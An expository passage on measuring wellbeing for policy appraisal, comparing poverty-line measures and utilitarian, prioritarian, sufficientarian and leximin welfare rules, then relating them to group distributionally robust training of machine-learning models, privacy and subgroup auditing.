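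Rewarding progress at several cutoffs also makes each one less important. For schools, the research centre C-SAIL recommends an index that has as many performance categories as possible and gives more weight to pupils' growth than to their level. A wellbeing programme could similarly follow the same people over time and reward increases in their scores. An agency would then get credit for helping someone move from 1 to 2, but no more than for helping someone move from 8 to 9.

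Adding up the headcounts for several lines has a similar limitation. In Cotofan's data, the shares at or below 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.7%, 1.0%, 1.9%, 3.1% and 5.2%. Their sum is about 12%, or 0.12, which is also the average number of points by which people fall short of 5, counting everyone at 5 or above as zero. An agency rewarded for reducing this sum would have no reason to favour people near the line, but it would also have no reason to favour the most miserable, so it would help whoever cost the least to help.

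### Measuring depth

The squared gap does favour people with the lowest scores, but it assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which a headcount does not. It also depends heavily on a few answers. In a sample of 1,000 people, about seven would answer 0, and they would account for nearly half of the total. Some of them may have misunderstood the scale or answered carelessly, since twice as many people answer 0 as 1. An office could publish the squared gap beside the headcounts, but rewarding an agency for annual changes in it would often mean rewarding chance.

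### Keeping the line secret

An agency can't target people just below the cutoff if it doesn't know where the cutoff is. Suppose the office picks the cutoff at random between 0 and 5 after the survey, with every value equally likely. A person who scores 1 then has an 80% chance of being below it, while someone who scores 3 has a 40% chance and someone who scores 4 has a 20% chance. On average, the headcount equals the poverty gap measured from 5, so an agency trying to lower the headcount has no reason to favour people near 5.

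The office could give priority to people with the lowest scores by making low lines more likely to be drawn. If each person's chance of being below the line is their shortfall divided by 5, then squared, the three probabilities become 64%, 16% and 4%, and the average headcount equals the squared gap.

But the office could create the same incentives by publishing the gap or the squared gap directly. A random line would only add noise, since the headcount could rise from one year to the next because the second draw was higher. Keeping the line secret would also let a government choose the most flattering one after seeing the results, unless an independent body drew it in public.

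The example town shows what a higher line and a depth measure could add when used together. With the line at 6, the total shortfall if everyone is counted is 80 points now, 180 under policy A, 40 under policy B and 120 under policy C, so B ranks first and A last. In a perfectly weighted survey of the people on the sampling frame, the shortfall is 60 points under policy A and zero under both B and C.

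## Rules that give more weight to the worst off

The squared gap gives people more weight the further they fall below a chosen line, and it ignores everyone above the line. Economists and philosophers have proposed more general rules, called social welfare functions, that turn everyone's wellbeing into one ranking of outcomes. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are people's levels of wellbeing, four of the best known are:

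- Utilitarian: rank outcomes by the sum *u*₁ + *u*₂ + …
- Prioritarian: rank them by *g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂) + …, where *g* is a concave function, meaning that it rises with wellbeing but by less and less. The square root is an example.
- Sufficientarian: choose a level *z* that counts as enough and rank outcomes by the sum of *g*(*u*), treating anyone above *z* as if they were at *z*. If two outcomes tie, add up wellbeing again, this time treating anyone below *z* as if they were at *z*.
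- Leximin: compare the worst-off person in each outcome. If they are equally badly off, compare the next worst off, and so on.

Economists often use one family of functions for the prioritarian rule:

*g*(*u*) = *u*^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

With α = 0, the rule is the utilitarian sum. With α = 0.5, it gives the same ranking as summing the square roots of the scores, and with α = 2, it sums minus one over each score. As α grows, the ranking approaches leximin.

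The rules differ in how easily many small gains can make up for one person's loss. If someone's life satisfaction falls from 4 to 3, the number of people at 7.5 who would have to gain 0.1 points each to compensate is:

| Rule | People who must gain 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 10 |
| Square root | 15 |
| Minus one over the score | 48 |
| Sufficientarian, with 5 as enough | No number is large enough |
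| Leximin | No number is large enough |

### The utilitarian sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for judging policies by the sum of wellbeing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains both. In one, you choose between societies as if you had an equal chance of being anyone in them. In the example town, you would have a 90% chance of belonging to the majority, a 6% chance of belonging to the minority and a 4% chance of being outside the sampling frame. If you wanted the highest expected wellbeing, you would choose the policy with the highest mean, which is also the policy with the highest sum if the population size is fixed.

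Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem about risk. It assumes that society should choose between risky options by their expected value, and should never reject an option that gives everyone better prospects. Given a few further assumptions, including that everyone counts equally, the only rule that fits is to add up everyone's wellbeing.

Both arguments assume that a risky option is as good for a person as the average wellbeing it offers them. An even chance of gaining or losing a point would then be neither good nor bad for anyone. If people have reason to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, the same arguments can lead to a prioritarian rule instead.

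The main objection to the sum is that it doesn't reflect how wellbeing is distributed. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having to choose where to live with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, gave numbers for the choice. In the city, where the disabled child can get treatment, the healthy child's wellbeing is 20 and the disabled child's is 10. In the suburb, the figures are 25 and 9. The sum is higher in the suburb (34, compared with 30 in the city), but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child.

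A utilitarian can reply that one child gains five units from the suburb while the other loses only one, and that a bigger benefit should count for more, whoever receives it. Many of our intuitions about helping poor people concern money, which does more good for people who have little of it. A sum of wellbeing already includes that extra good. Nagel's case is harder for utilitarians because the worse-off child gains less by stipulation.

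### The priority view

Parfit argued that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". The benefit to the disabled child is smaller, but on this view each unit of it has more moral weight.

The amount of extra weight depends on the function. With the square root of the score, the suburb still ranks higher, at 8.00 to 7.63. With minus one over the score, the city ranks narrowly higher, at −0.150 to −0.151. Parfit gave no formula and thought people would have to use their judgement.

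The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends the priority view by comparing the claims that people have on each outcome. Suppose a policy takes one point of wellbeing from Iris, who is well off, and gives it to Juan, who is badly off and is still worse off than her afterward. Both have one point at stake, so adding up wellbeing gives their claims equal weight. But if people's level of wellbeing affects the strength of their claims at all, Juan's claim must be stronger.

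There is also a mathematical argument. Suppose a ranking depends only on people's wellbeing, treats everyone impartially and counts any gain that harms nobody as an improvement. It must be prioritarian if it also meets three conditions:

- A transfer like the one from Iris to Juan is an improvement.
- People whose wellbeing is the same in both outcomes do not affect the ranking.
- Tiny changes in wellbeing do not overturn a clear ranking.

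The utilitarian sum fails the first condition and leximin fails the third. The sufficientarian rule fails the third and, above its line, the first. An egalitarian might reject the second condition. Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. He compares two cases in which the planet's inhabitants have the same wellbeing, but are worse off than everyone else in the universe in one and better off in the other. He thinks the travellers should make a larger sacrifice to divert the asteroid in the first case.

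Some philosophers doubt that the priority view is a separate theory from utilitarianism. If we relabel *g*(*u*) as "wellbeing", the prioritarian sum becomes a utilitarian one. Prioritarians answer that we should first measure how much people benefit and then decide how much those benefits matter. That is difficult with life satisfaction. A utilitarian who thinks that steps near the bottom of the scale represent larger gains could give survey answers the same weights as a prioritarian.

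### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is an improvement in at least one respect, even if nobody gains. For example, if half the population were blind, blinding everyone else would be good in one way, because it would create equality. Few egalitarians would want to do this, because most of them also care about how well off people are. But Parfit thought many people would find it impossible to believe that there would be anything good about it, and he called this the levelling-down objection.

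The standard deviation has the same problem, since it can fall when people who are doing well become worse off and nobody gains. A prioritarian sum always gets worse when someone's wellbeing falls and nobody else's rises.

The priority view avoids the objection because its weights depend on how badly off people are, not on the gap between them. Parfit compared this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody else existed.

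Any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality, so an egalitarian and a prioritarian could agree on every policy for different reasons. They would disagree only about whether a loss that made people more equal was good in any way.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection, which he thinks depends on the principle that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. His counterexample is a woman who can either conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child who will be happy. Waiting seems better, but it is not better for the first child, who would never exist.

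Prioritarians can accept Temkin's example and still reject levelling down. If four people have wellbeing levels of 3, 7, 10 and 15, and these fall to 1, 1, 5 and 5, it is hard to see what someone who cares about fairness would welcome in the change.

### Risk within one life

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that the priority view gives bad advice when only one person is involved. In the encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and has to choose a treatment before she knows which:

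| | If severe | If slight | Average wellbeing | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.29 |

If Anandi cares only about her expected wellbeing, she should choose the second treatment. A doctor who maximised the expected square root of her wellbeing would give her the first, even though the choice affects no one else.

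Now suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and the doctor can treat only one of them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the doctor has a reason to favour Bernard that is missing in Anandi's case, because he and Chimwala are separate people with competing claims. The square root gives the same answer in both cases, so it seems to leave out this reason.

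Some prioritarians reply that their rule applies only to conflicts between people, which leaves Anandi free to maximise her own expected wellbeing. Others think it reasonable to give extra weight to the future in which she is worse off. Parfit (2012) proposes a hybrid rule based on both what people can expect and how they end up. Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, questions whether the health care surveys that Otsuka and Voorhoeve started from support their argument.

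A third option is to calculate each person's expected wellbeing first and then take its square root. Anandi then gets the treatment she would choose for herself, but this method also has a flaw. Suppose a coin toss will put one of two people at 80 and the other at 20. Each expects 50, so the method rates the toss as equal to giving both 50 for certain. But whichever way the coin lands, the result scores lower on the square-root scale than both people having 50.

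Taking the square root of the final outcomes avoids that flaw but has the opposite one. It ranks 46 for each person above the coin toss, although both could expect more from the toss. No prioritarian rule, nor any other rule that favours transfers from Iris to Juan, can avoid both problems. The utilitarian sum avoids them because such transfers don't change it.

Whether an analyst takes square roots before or after averaging matters for policy appraisal because trials usually report average effects. Suppose a programme enrols people who score 5, and half of them rise to 7.2 while half fall to 3. The average rises by 0.1 points, so an analyst who takes the square root of the average would consider the programme worthwhile, but one who averages the square roots of individual scores would reject it.

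### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether people have enough, not whether they have the same. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. If the units were shared equally, each person would get four and everyone would die, whereas eight people could survive if they got five each.

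Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, rejects equality because of levelling down, but also thinks priority goes too far. A prioritarian has to favour the rich over the super-rich, though neither group seems to need anyone's concern. Crisp suggests that priority comes from compassion, and that "enough" is the level at which compassion for a person ends.

Paula Casal's 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* accepts that it can matter whether people have enough, but criticises the claim that distribution stops mattering once they do. The encyclopedia gives an example in which half the population lives for 300 years and half for 100, and even the shorter life is enough. If a drug could give everyone 200 years instead, many people would think that fairer, although the sufficientarian total is the same.

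Crisp could reply by setting the line higher, but then someone just short of "enough" would take absolute priority over any number of people just above it, however small the benefit to that person. Setting the line lower reduces this problem but leaves more people above it, where distribution does not count.

### Leximin

The case for leximin starts with the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) also asks people to choose a society without knowing their place in it. Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls thought they should not assume they had an equal chance of being anyone. They are choosing once, for their whole lives, and have no sound basis for assigning probabilities, so he thought they should make the worst position as good as possible. This is the maximin rule, to which leximin adds the tie-breaks.

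The economist Amartya Sen gave another reason in the 1970s. If a disabled person gets less satisfaction from each pound than other people, a government that maximises total satisfaction will give that person less money, even though they are already worse off. Sen thought a fair rule should not do this.

Another economist, Peter Hammond, turned this concern into a precise condition. When a choice affects only two people, and one of them is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen, Hammond's condition requires the option that is better for the worse-off person. Anyone who accepts this condition, treats people impartially and counts a gain that harms nobody as an improvement has to accept leximin.

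But Hammond's condition does not depend on how much each person gains or loses. In the example town, leximin would rank a policy as an improvement if it raised one of the 40 people outside the frame from 4.0 to 4.1 and lowered all 960 people on the frame from 7.5 to 4.2. It would also rank that 0.1-point gain above a one-point gain for each of the 960.

Rawls replied that his principle is for designing a society's basic institutions, not for judging every imaginable trade. He also came to define the worst off by their share of "primary goods", such as rights and income, instead of their satisfaction. This makes such extreme cases less likely to arise but does not make leximin's ranking of the options in them more plausible. A council choosing between small local policies can't rely on Rawls's answer either, because he did not have those choices in mind.

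### What each rule needs from the data

In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparisons of people's levels of wellbeing, such as whether Ann is worse off than Ben, from comparisons of changes in their wellbeing, such as whether Ann would gain more than Ben from a concert ticket. Maximin requires only comparisons of levels, while the utilitarian sum requires only comparisons of changes.

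| Rule | What the scores have to show |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Whether one person's gain is larger than another's |
| Prioritarian sum | The same, plus how well off each person is |
| Sufficientarian rule | The same as the prioritarian sum, plus who has enough |
| Leximin | Who is worse off than whom |

Leximin therefore suits an ordinal scale, where the steps between scores may be unequal. If everyone uses the scale in the same way, relabelling the scores without changing their order cannot change leximin's ranking. The sum's ranking of policies A and B, however, can reverse if the steps are slightly unequal.

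Using the square root of the score, or minus one over the score, also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to every score preserves the order of the scores and the gaps between them, but among people on the sampling frame it reverses the ranking of A and B under minus one over the score. That function also goes to minus infinity at 0, and some people answer 0. An office would have to shift the scale or set a minimum value, and that choice could determine which policy came first.

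A different practical problem with leximin is that, like the squared gap, it depends heavily on a few answers, some of which may be mistakes. In any large British survey, the worst-off respondents score 0 under every policy, so leximin compares policies by how many people answer 0. The prioritarian sum uses everyone's answers, so with a mildly concave function such as the square root it depends much less on the 0s.

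Under the sum, the prioritarian rule and leximin, people whose wellbeing is the same under either policy cannot affect which policy is better. An office evaluating a hostel programme would therefore need scores only from the people the programme affects, who are often those a household survey misses.

### The rules in the example town

With the square root, the totals for the example town are:

| | People on the frame | Everyone |
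|---|---|---|
| Now | 2,611.7 | 2,691.7 |
| Policy A | 2,631.6 | 2,700.8 |
| Policy B | 2,623.5 | 2,712.9 |
| Policy C | 2,623.5 | 2,692.8 |

Among people on the frame, the rule ranks Policy A first even though it gives extra weight to the minority that A harms. The minority's losses do not outweigh small gains for 15 times as many people. Policy B ranks first only when the 40 people outside the frame are also counted.

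The other rules give these results:

| Rule | Best for people on the frame | Ranking for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | A | B, A, C, now |
| Square root | A | B, A, C, now |
| Minus one over the score | B and C tie | B, now, C, A |
| Sufficientarian, with 5 as enough | A | B, now, A, C |
| Sufficientarian, with 6 as enough | B and C tie | B, now, C, A |
| Leximin | B and C tie | B, now, C, A |

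In the α family of functions, B ranks above A among people on the frame once α exceeds about 1.6. But no value of α, and no other rule in the table, can distinguish B from C without data on the 40 people who gain a point under one and lose a point under the other. A council that used leximin on the survey data might choose C and leave the worst-off people in town at 3.0.

When everyone is counted, a more concave function makes B's lead harder to overturn. For A to overtake B, the majority would have to gain 0.23 points under the sum, 0.28 with the square root and 0.60 with minus one over the score.

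### How much priority the public wants

Theory does not settle how concave the function should be, so some researchers have asked the public. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 British adults through the polling company YouGov. Respondents learned that helping someone move from 2 to 3 on the life satisfaction scale was worth 100 units. They then used sliders to rate the importance of each higher step from 0 to 100. The median answers were:

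| Step | Median importance |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) |
| 3 to 4 | 83 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 |

These answers correspond to an α of 0.48, very close to the square root. Other ways of analysing the data give values from 0.39 to 0.62.

About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all. This group had an α of −0.10, which means they gave roughly equal weight to every step. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. Layard and Oparina therefore think the α of 0.48 may understate how much priority the public wants.

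The design may bias the results in the other direction. Respondents could not rate any step above 100, so they could not say that moving from 9 to 10 mattered more than moving from 2 to 3. They may also have thought that a step near the bottom was a bigger improvement in someone's life, rather than an equal improvement that mattered more. Layard and Oparina assume that the steps are equal, but the answers to their question don't show which of these views respondents held.

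Very satisfied people wanted less priority for the worst off. α was 0.14 among respondents who scored their own lives at 10, compared with 0.53 among those who scored 2 or less. Younger people and people who gave to charity favoured more priority than others. Views did not differ significantly between the nations of the UK.

People give much more priority to the worst off when asked to choose between gambles. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* reports a study in which 300 British adults took the role of a policymaker. They could give everyone the same life or choose a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off, without knowing which group they would be in themselves. Leaving aside gambles that involved death, 87% were averse to inequality, and the median participant gave a loss about four times the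 weight of a gain of similar size, compared with about twice the weight when the risk was only to themselves. Political views made no significant difference.

Layard and Oparina compared the two studies by setting the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. On that scale, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only between about 2 and 12 in the gambles. The gambles imply an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. The direct question therefore puts policy A first among people on the frame, while the gambles put B and C first. Research on income shows a similar split, with α usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers between rich and poor, and between 1 and 3 or more when they compare whole societies.

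The gambles may overstate the public's aversion to inequality, because people tend to exaggerate small probabilities and some of the odds were as low as one in a million. Correcting for this reduces the estimated aversion but does not remove it.

Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) reviewed surveys and laboratory experiments in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and found that many people reject the principle that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement. People also care about why incomes differ, which none of the four rules takes into account. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that a majority would not necessarily support prioritarian policies.

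### Weighting WELLBYs

A WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, currently has the same value whoever gains it. Layard and Oparina propose multiplying it by the median importance of that one-point step. In their example, one policy moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more WELLBYs, but the first has the higher total after weighting, 100,000 compared with 75,000.

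The weights are only relative, so the Treasury would also have to decide which step keeps the standard price of £13,000. If it chose the step from 7 to 8, where most Britons are, a step from 2 to 3 would be worth about £21,700 and a step from 9 to 10 about £10,600. For the example town, this gives the following values per year:

| | Unweighted, everyone | Weighted, everyone | Weighted, people on the frame |
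|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | £1,040,000 | £685,000 | £1,404,000 |
| Policy B | £1,300,000 | £1,590,000 | £897,000 |
| Policy C | £260,000 | £178,000 | £897,000 |

On a full count, the weights increase B's lead over A from £260,000 to about £905,000. B would then stay ahead even if it cost £300,000 a year more, an increase that would put A first without the weights.

If the Treasury instead kept £13,000 for the step from 2 to 3, every weighted value would fall by 40%. The order of the three policies would not change, but some programmes would no longer be worth their cost.

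The Treasury already gives extra weight to income gains for poorer people. Weighting WELLBYs as well would not necessarily count the same thing twice, because the income weights reflect how much more a pound does for someone with little money, while the WELLBY weights would reflect how much more a given gain in satisfaction matters when it goes to someone less satisfied. A poor person who is very satisfied would get extra weight only for gains in income, and a rich person who is miserable would get it only for gains in satisfaction.

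These weights would help the 40 people outside the frame only if the appraisal included them. Their weight of 4.0 would be the highest in town, but an appraisal based on the household survey would still put A more than £500,000 ahead of B.

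## Training for the worst-served group

Maximin and leximin rank policies by how they affect the people left worst off. Some machine-learning researchers train models in a similar way, looking for the model with the lowest error on whichever group it serves worst. A speech recogniser can be accurate for most users and still mishear people with a minority accent, because they contribute little to its average error.

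### Average loss and worst-group loss

A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Let θ be the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), *L*_g(θ) the average loss on group *g*, and *p*_g the group's share of the training data. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, looks for

minimum over θ of *p*₁*L*₁(θ) + *p*₂*L*₂(θ) + …

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the fixed shares with the least favourable weights:

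minimum over θ of maximum over *q* of *q*₁*L*₁(θ) + *q*₂*L*₂(θ) + …

where the weights *q* are at least 0 and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is the same as minimising the worst group's loss. The resulting ceiling on expected loss holds for any later mix of the same groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this property for clinical data, where the groups are patients who had different sets of tests and the mix may change as medical practice does.

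Other researchers had already trained models on worst-group loss when Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it work for large neural networks. Their algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. It multiplies each group's weight by exp(*η* × the group's loss), where *η* is a step size, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
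2. It changes the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and *η* is 0.5. After one weight update, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.88 after five weight updates. In practice, updating the model lowers that group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

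An older algorithm trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, which made training less stable. Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss if the loss is a convex function of the parameters. Neural networks do not meet that condition, so the evidence for using the algorithm on them comes from experiments.

### The first results

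Sagawa and colleagues tested models on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. Another task was to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The third was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

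At first, Group DRO helped little on two of the three tasks because the networks could memorise the training data, which left almost no loss in any group for the group weights to act on. On the celebrity photos, both methods classified at least 99.9% of every group's training examples correctly but only 41.1% of the worst group's test examples.

The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data so closely, either with a penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. With the best settings, the accuracies on new examples were:

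| Task | Average, ordinary training | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Giving small groups a fixed extra weight did almost as well on the photos. On the sentences, it left the worst group's accuracy at 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training, because a small group is not always the hardest to learn.

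### Later tests and variants

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared Group DRO with other corrections for image models when data were scarce and the shortcut was very strong. It found that many of the methods are hard to use in practice because they need group labels, which are often too expensive to collect by hand. It also found that checking accuracy on examples held back from training is an unreliable way to choose settings when only a few of those examples come from the minority. The most consistent method in its tests added artificially altered images to the training data.

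A lower group loss does not guarantee better answers either. In a labelling task in *STaR-DRO* (2026), the standard method reduced average group loss but also reduced the F1 score, which falls when labels are missed or wrongly applied. The score dropped by 2.11 points for the main codes and 1.35 for the sub-codes. A version with a different reweighting rule raised both scores by 1.13 points.

Other variants address differences between a group's training data and the people the model is later used on. In simulations reported in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025), Group DRO matched a newer method until the distribution of inputs shifted, and then had a higher worst-case loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method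 that guards against any distribution within a chosen distance of each group's data. Its algorithm makes the training examples harder before each update of the group weights and the model. This could help with a survey whose respondents differ from the rest of their group, but someone would have to guess how large the difference might be.

### Groups without labels

Often nobody knows which groups a model serves badly. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues assume only that each group makes up at least a share *a* of the data. They minimise the model's worst expected loss over all distributions within (1/*a* − 1)² of the data, measured by chi-squared divergence. These include the distribution of every subgroup with a share of *a* or more, so the worst loss is an upper bound on each subgroup's expected loss.

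The same quantity has a simpler form:

robust loss = minimum over *η* of *C* × √(average of max(loss − *η*, 0)²) + *η*

where *C* = √(2(1/*a* − 1)² + 1) and *η* is now a cutoff. People with a loss below *η* do not count, and everyone else counts by the square of the excess. This is much like the squared gap below a poverty line, except that the calculation chooses the line.

In the example town, a person's loss is 10 minus their life satisfaction score. If the council protects every subgroup that makes up at least 6% of the people on the sampling frame, the robust loss is 5.0 under policy A and 3.0 under B and C. The council would reject A without knowing who belonged to the minority.

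### Users who leave

A badly served group can also disappear from the data. Hashimoto and colleagues model this as

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

where fewer people stay when their loss is higher. If 100 new people join a group each round and 90% of users stay, the group settles at 1,000 people. If 80% stay, it settles at 500. The developer then retrains the model on the remaining users, which can make it worse for the group that shrank.

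Even a fair starting point can be unstable. Suppose one group of users wants the answer −1 and another wants 1, loss is the squared distance from what they want, and the share of each group that stays each round is exp(−loss). With 500 users in each group, the answer with the lowest average loss is 0, which serves both groups equally well. If 550 users want 1 and 450 want −1, that answer moves to 0.1, so 44% of the larger group stay and 30% of the smaller one. If 316 new users join each group every round, the groups have 561 and 450 users in the next round, and the gap keeps growing.

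Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar problem with two equal groups. Ordinary training served both well at first, but after 500 rounds one had almost vanished from the data. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. It has to be used before a group disappears, since no algorithm can protect people who almost never appear in the data.

The researchers also tested text autocomplete with 1,000 online workers, who typed tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. Robust training raised median satisfaction among those typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other group. The workers did not choose what to type, and the researchers simulated later departures from their answers instead of observing them, so the test shows only what might happen in a real service.

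### When one group is left out

Group DRO has no direct control over a group whose loss is missing from its objective. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They assume that the population divides into at least two separate groups, that each has a positive share, and that the best models exist. The omitted group is in the data but has no label.

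Let E be a model with the lowest average loss. The proposition is that there is at least one group whose omission from Group DRO has one of these consequences:

- E is also optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on ordinary training.
- Some model that is optimal for the remaining groups has a higher loss than E on the omitted group.

The proof starts from the fact that any model whose group losses differ from E's must be worse than E for some group. Otherwise it would be at least as good for every group and better for at least one, so its average loss would be lower than E's.

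Let W be a model with the lowest possible worst-group loss across all groups, and call that loss *M*. Suppose first that W's group losses differ from E's. Then W is worse than E for some group G. We now leave G out. If no model can bring the worst loss among the remaining groups below *M*, W is still optimal for them and still worse than E for G. If some model can, let N be an optimal model for the remaining groups. N's loss on G must be at least as high as W's, because otherwise all of N's losses would be below *M*, which is the lowest possible worst-group loss. N is therefore also worse than E for G.

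Now suppose that every such W has the same group losses as E. This time we leave out the group that E serves best. If E is still optimal for the others, the first consequence holds. If not, some model N has a lower worst loss among them, and N must be worse than E for the omitted group. Otherwise, if E's losses differ between groups, N would have a lower worst-group loss than E overall, which is impossible. If E's losses are all equal, N would be at least as good for every group and better for some, so its average loss would be lower than E's, which is also impossible.

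The proposition is weaker than the warning it supports, because it guarantees its result only for at least one group and some optimal model, and its first consequence may involve no harm. Gourabathina and colleagues also built artificial data in which a shortcut that helped the model on the labelled groups misled it on an unlabelled one. Group DRO was 6 to 40 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training on the unlabelled group in the settings they report in detail.

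The results on real data are more encouraging. With only one identity labelled in a set of online comments, Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of all the groups was between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. On chest X-rays, with only race or gender labelled, it was about 70%, compared with 41.7%. Perhaps this worked because the errors in the labelled and unlabelled groups had a common cause. Incomplete labels can therefore help a great deal, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

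### The omitted group in the example town

If the council chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off group, its choice depends on which groups it knows about:

| Data the council has | Highest mean | Highest worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people, with three labelled groups | B | B |
| All 1,000 people, but no label for the 40 outside the frame | B | B and C tie |
| Only the 960 people on the frame | A | B and C tie |

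The proposition covers the second row, and both of its consequences hold there. Policy B has the highest mean and is among the best for the labelled groups. Policy C is also among the best for those groups, but it is worse for the 40. Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which protects every group of at least 4%, would select B.

An ordinary household survey matches the third row. Like leximin, the worst-group objective rules out A but cannot separate B from C, because the lowest score among surveyed groups is 7.0 under both. If the council took the money for outreach to the 40 people outside the sampling frame and used it to raise the minority to 7.1, C would rank above B. Methods that protect unlabelled groups do not help, because none of the 40 are in the data.

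### Small groups and outliers

A worst-group objective gives the most influence to groups that may have the least data. In the bird experiment, even with a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test examples than on training examples, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. This raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger constant helped small groups but hurt large ones. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also finds, in a theoretical analysis, that the groups with the fewest examples limit how well Group DRO works on new data.

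Wellbeing surveys would have a similar problem. Suppose 20 groups all have a true mean of 7.5, scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2, and 15 people in each group respond. The lowest of the 20 survey means will be about 6.5 on average. A council that always helped the lowest-scoring group would often be responding to chance variation.

Methods without group labels can also treat errors as a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that bad data, including examples planted by an adversary, can look just like a badly served group. Statisticians usually protect an estimate from outliers by giving them less weight, but their method gives outliers more. Mistaken answers of 0 in a life satisfaction survey would therefore get extra weight, as they do in the squared gap.

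### Privacy

Privacy rules can cancel much of the extra weight that small groups receive. The usual private training method limits, or "clips", each person's influence on a model update and then adds random noise. In the example town, if the majority and the minority on the frame each have half the total weight, a minority member counts for 8 units and a majority member for 0.53. If everyone's data would have equal influence before weighting and the limit is 1 unit, clipping reduces the minority member's influence from 15 times the majority member's to about 1.9 times.

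*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) presents a privacy-preserving training method that samples more people from badly served groups and adjusts the clipping limit, which caps each person's influence on training, for each group. The method had substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, without lowering average accuracy. Its privacy guarantee covers a person's features and outcome but not their group membership, which may be what a member of a persecuted minority most wants to hide. Extremely small groups can still have too little influence, because the privacy protection limits what each member contributes.

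### Auditing overlapping subgroups

A model can look fair when each characteristic is checked separately, yet still fail people who have a combination of them. Similarly, separate wellbeing figures for disabled people and for an ethnic minority can hide how badly disabled members of that minority are doing.

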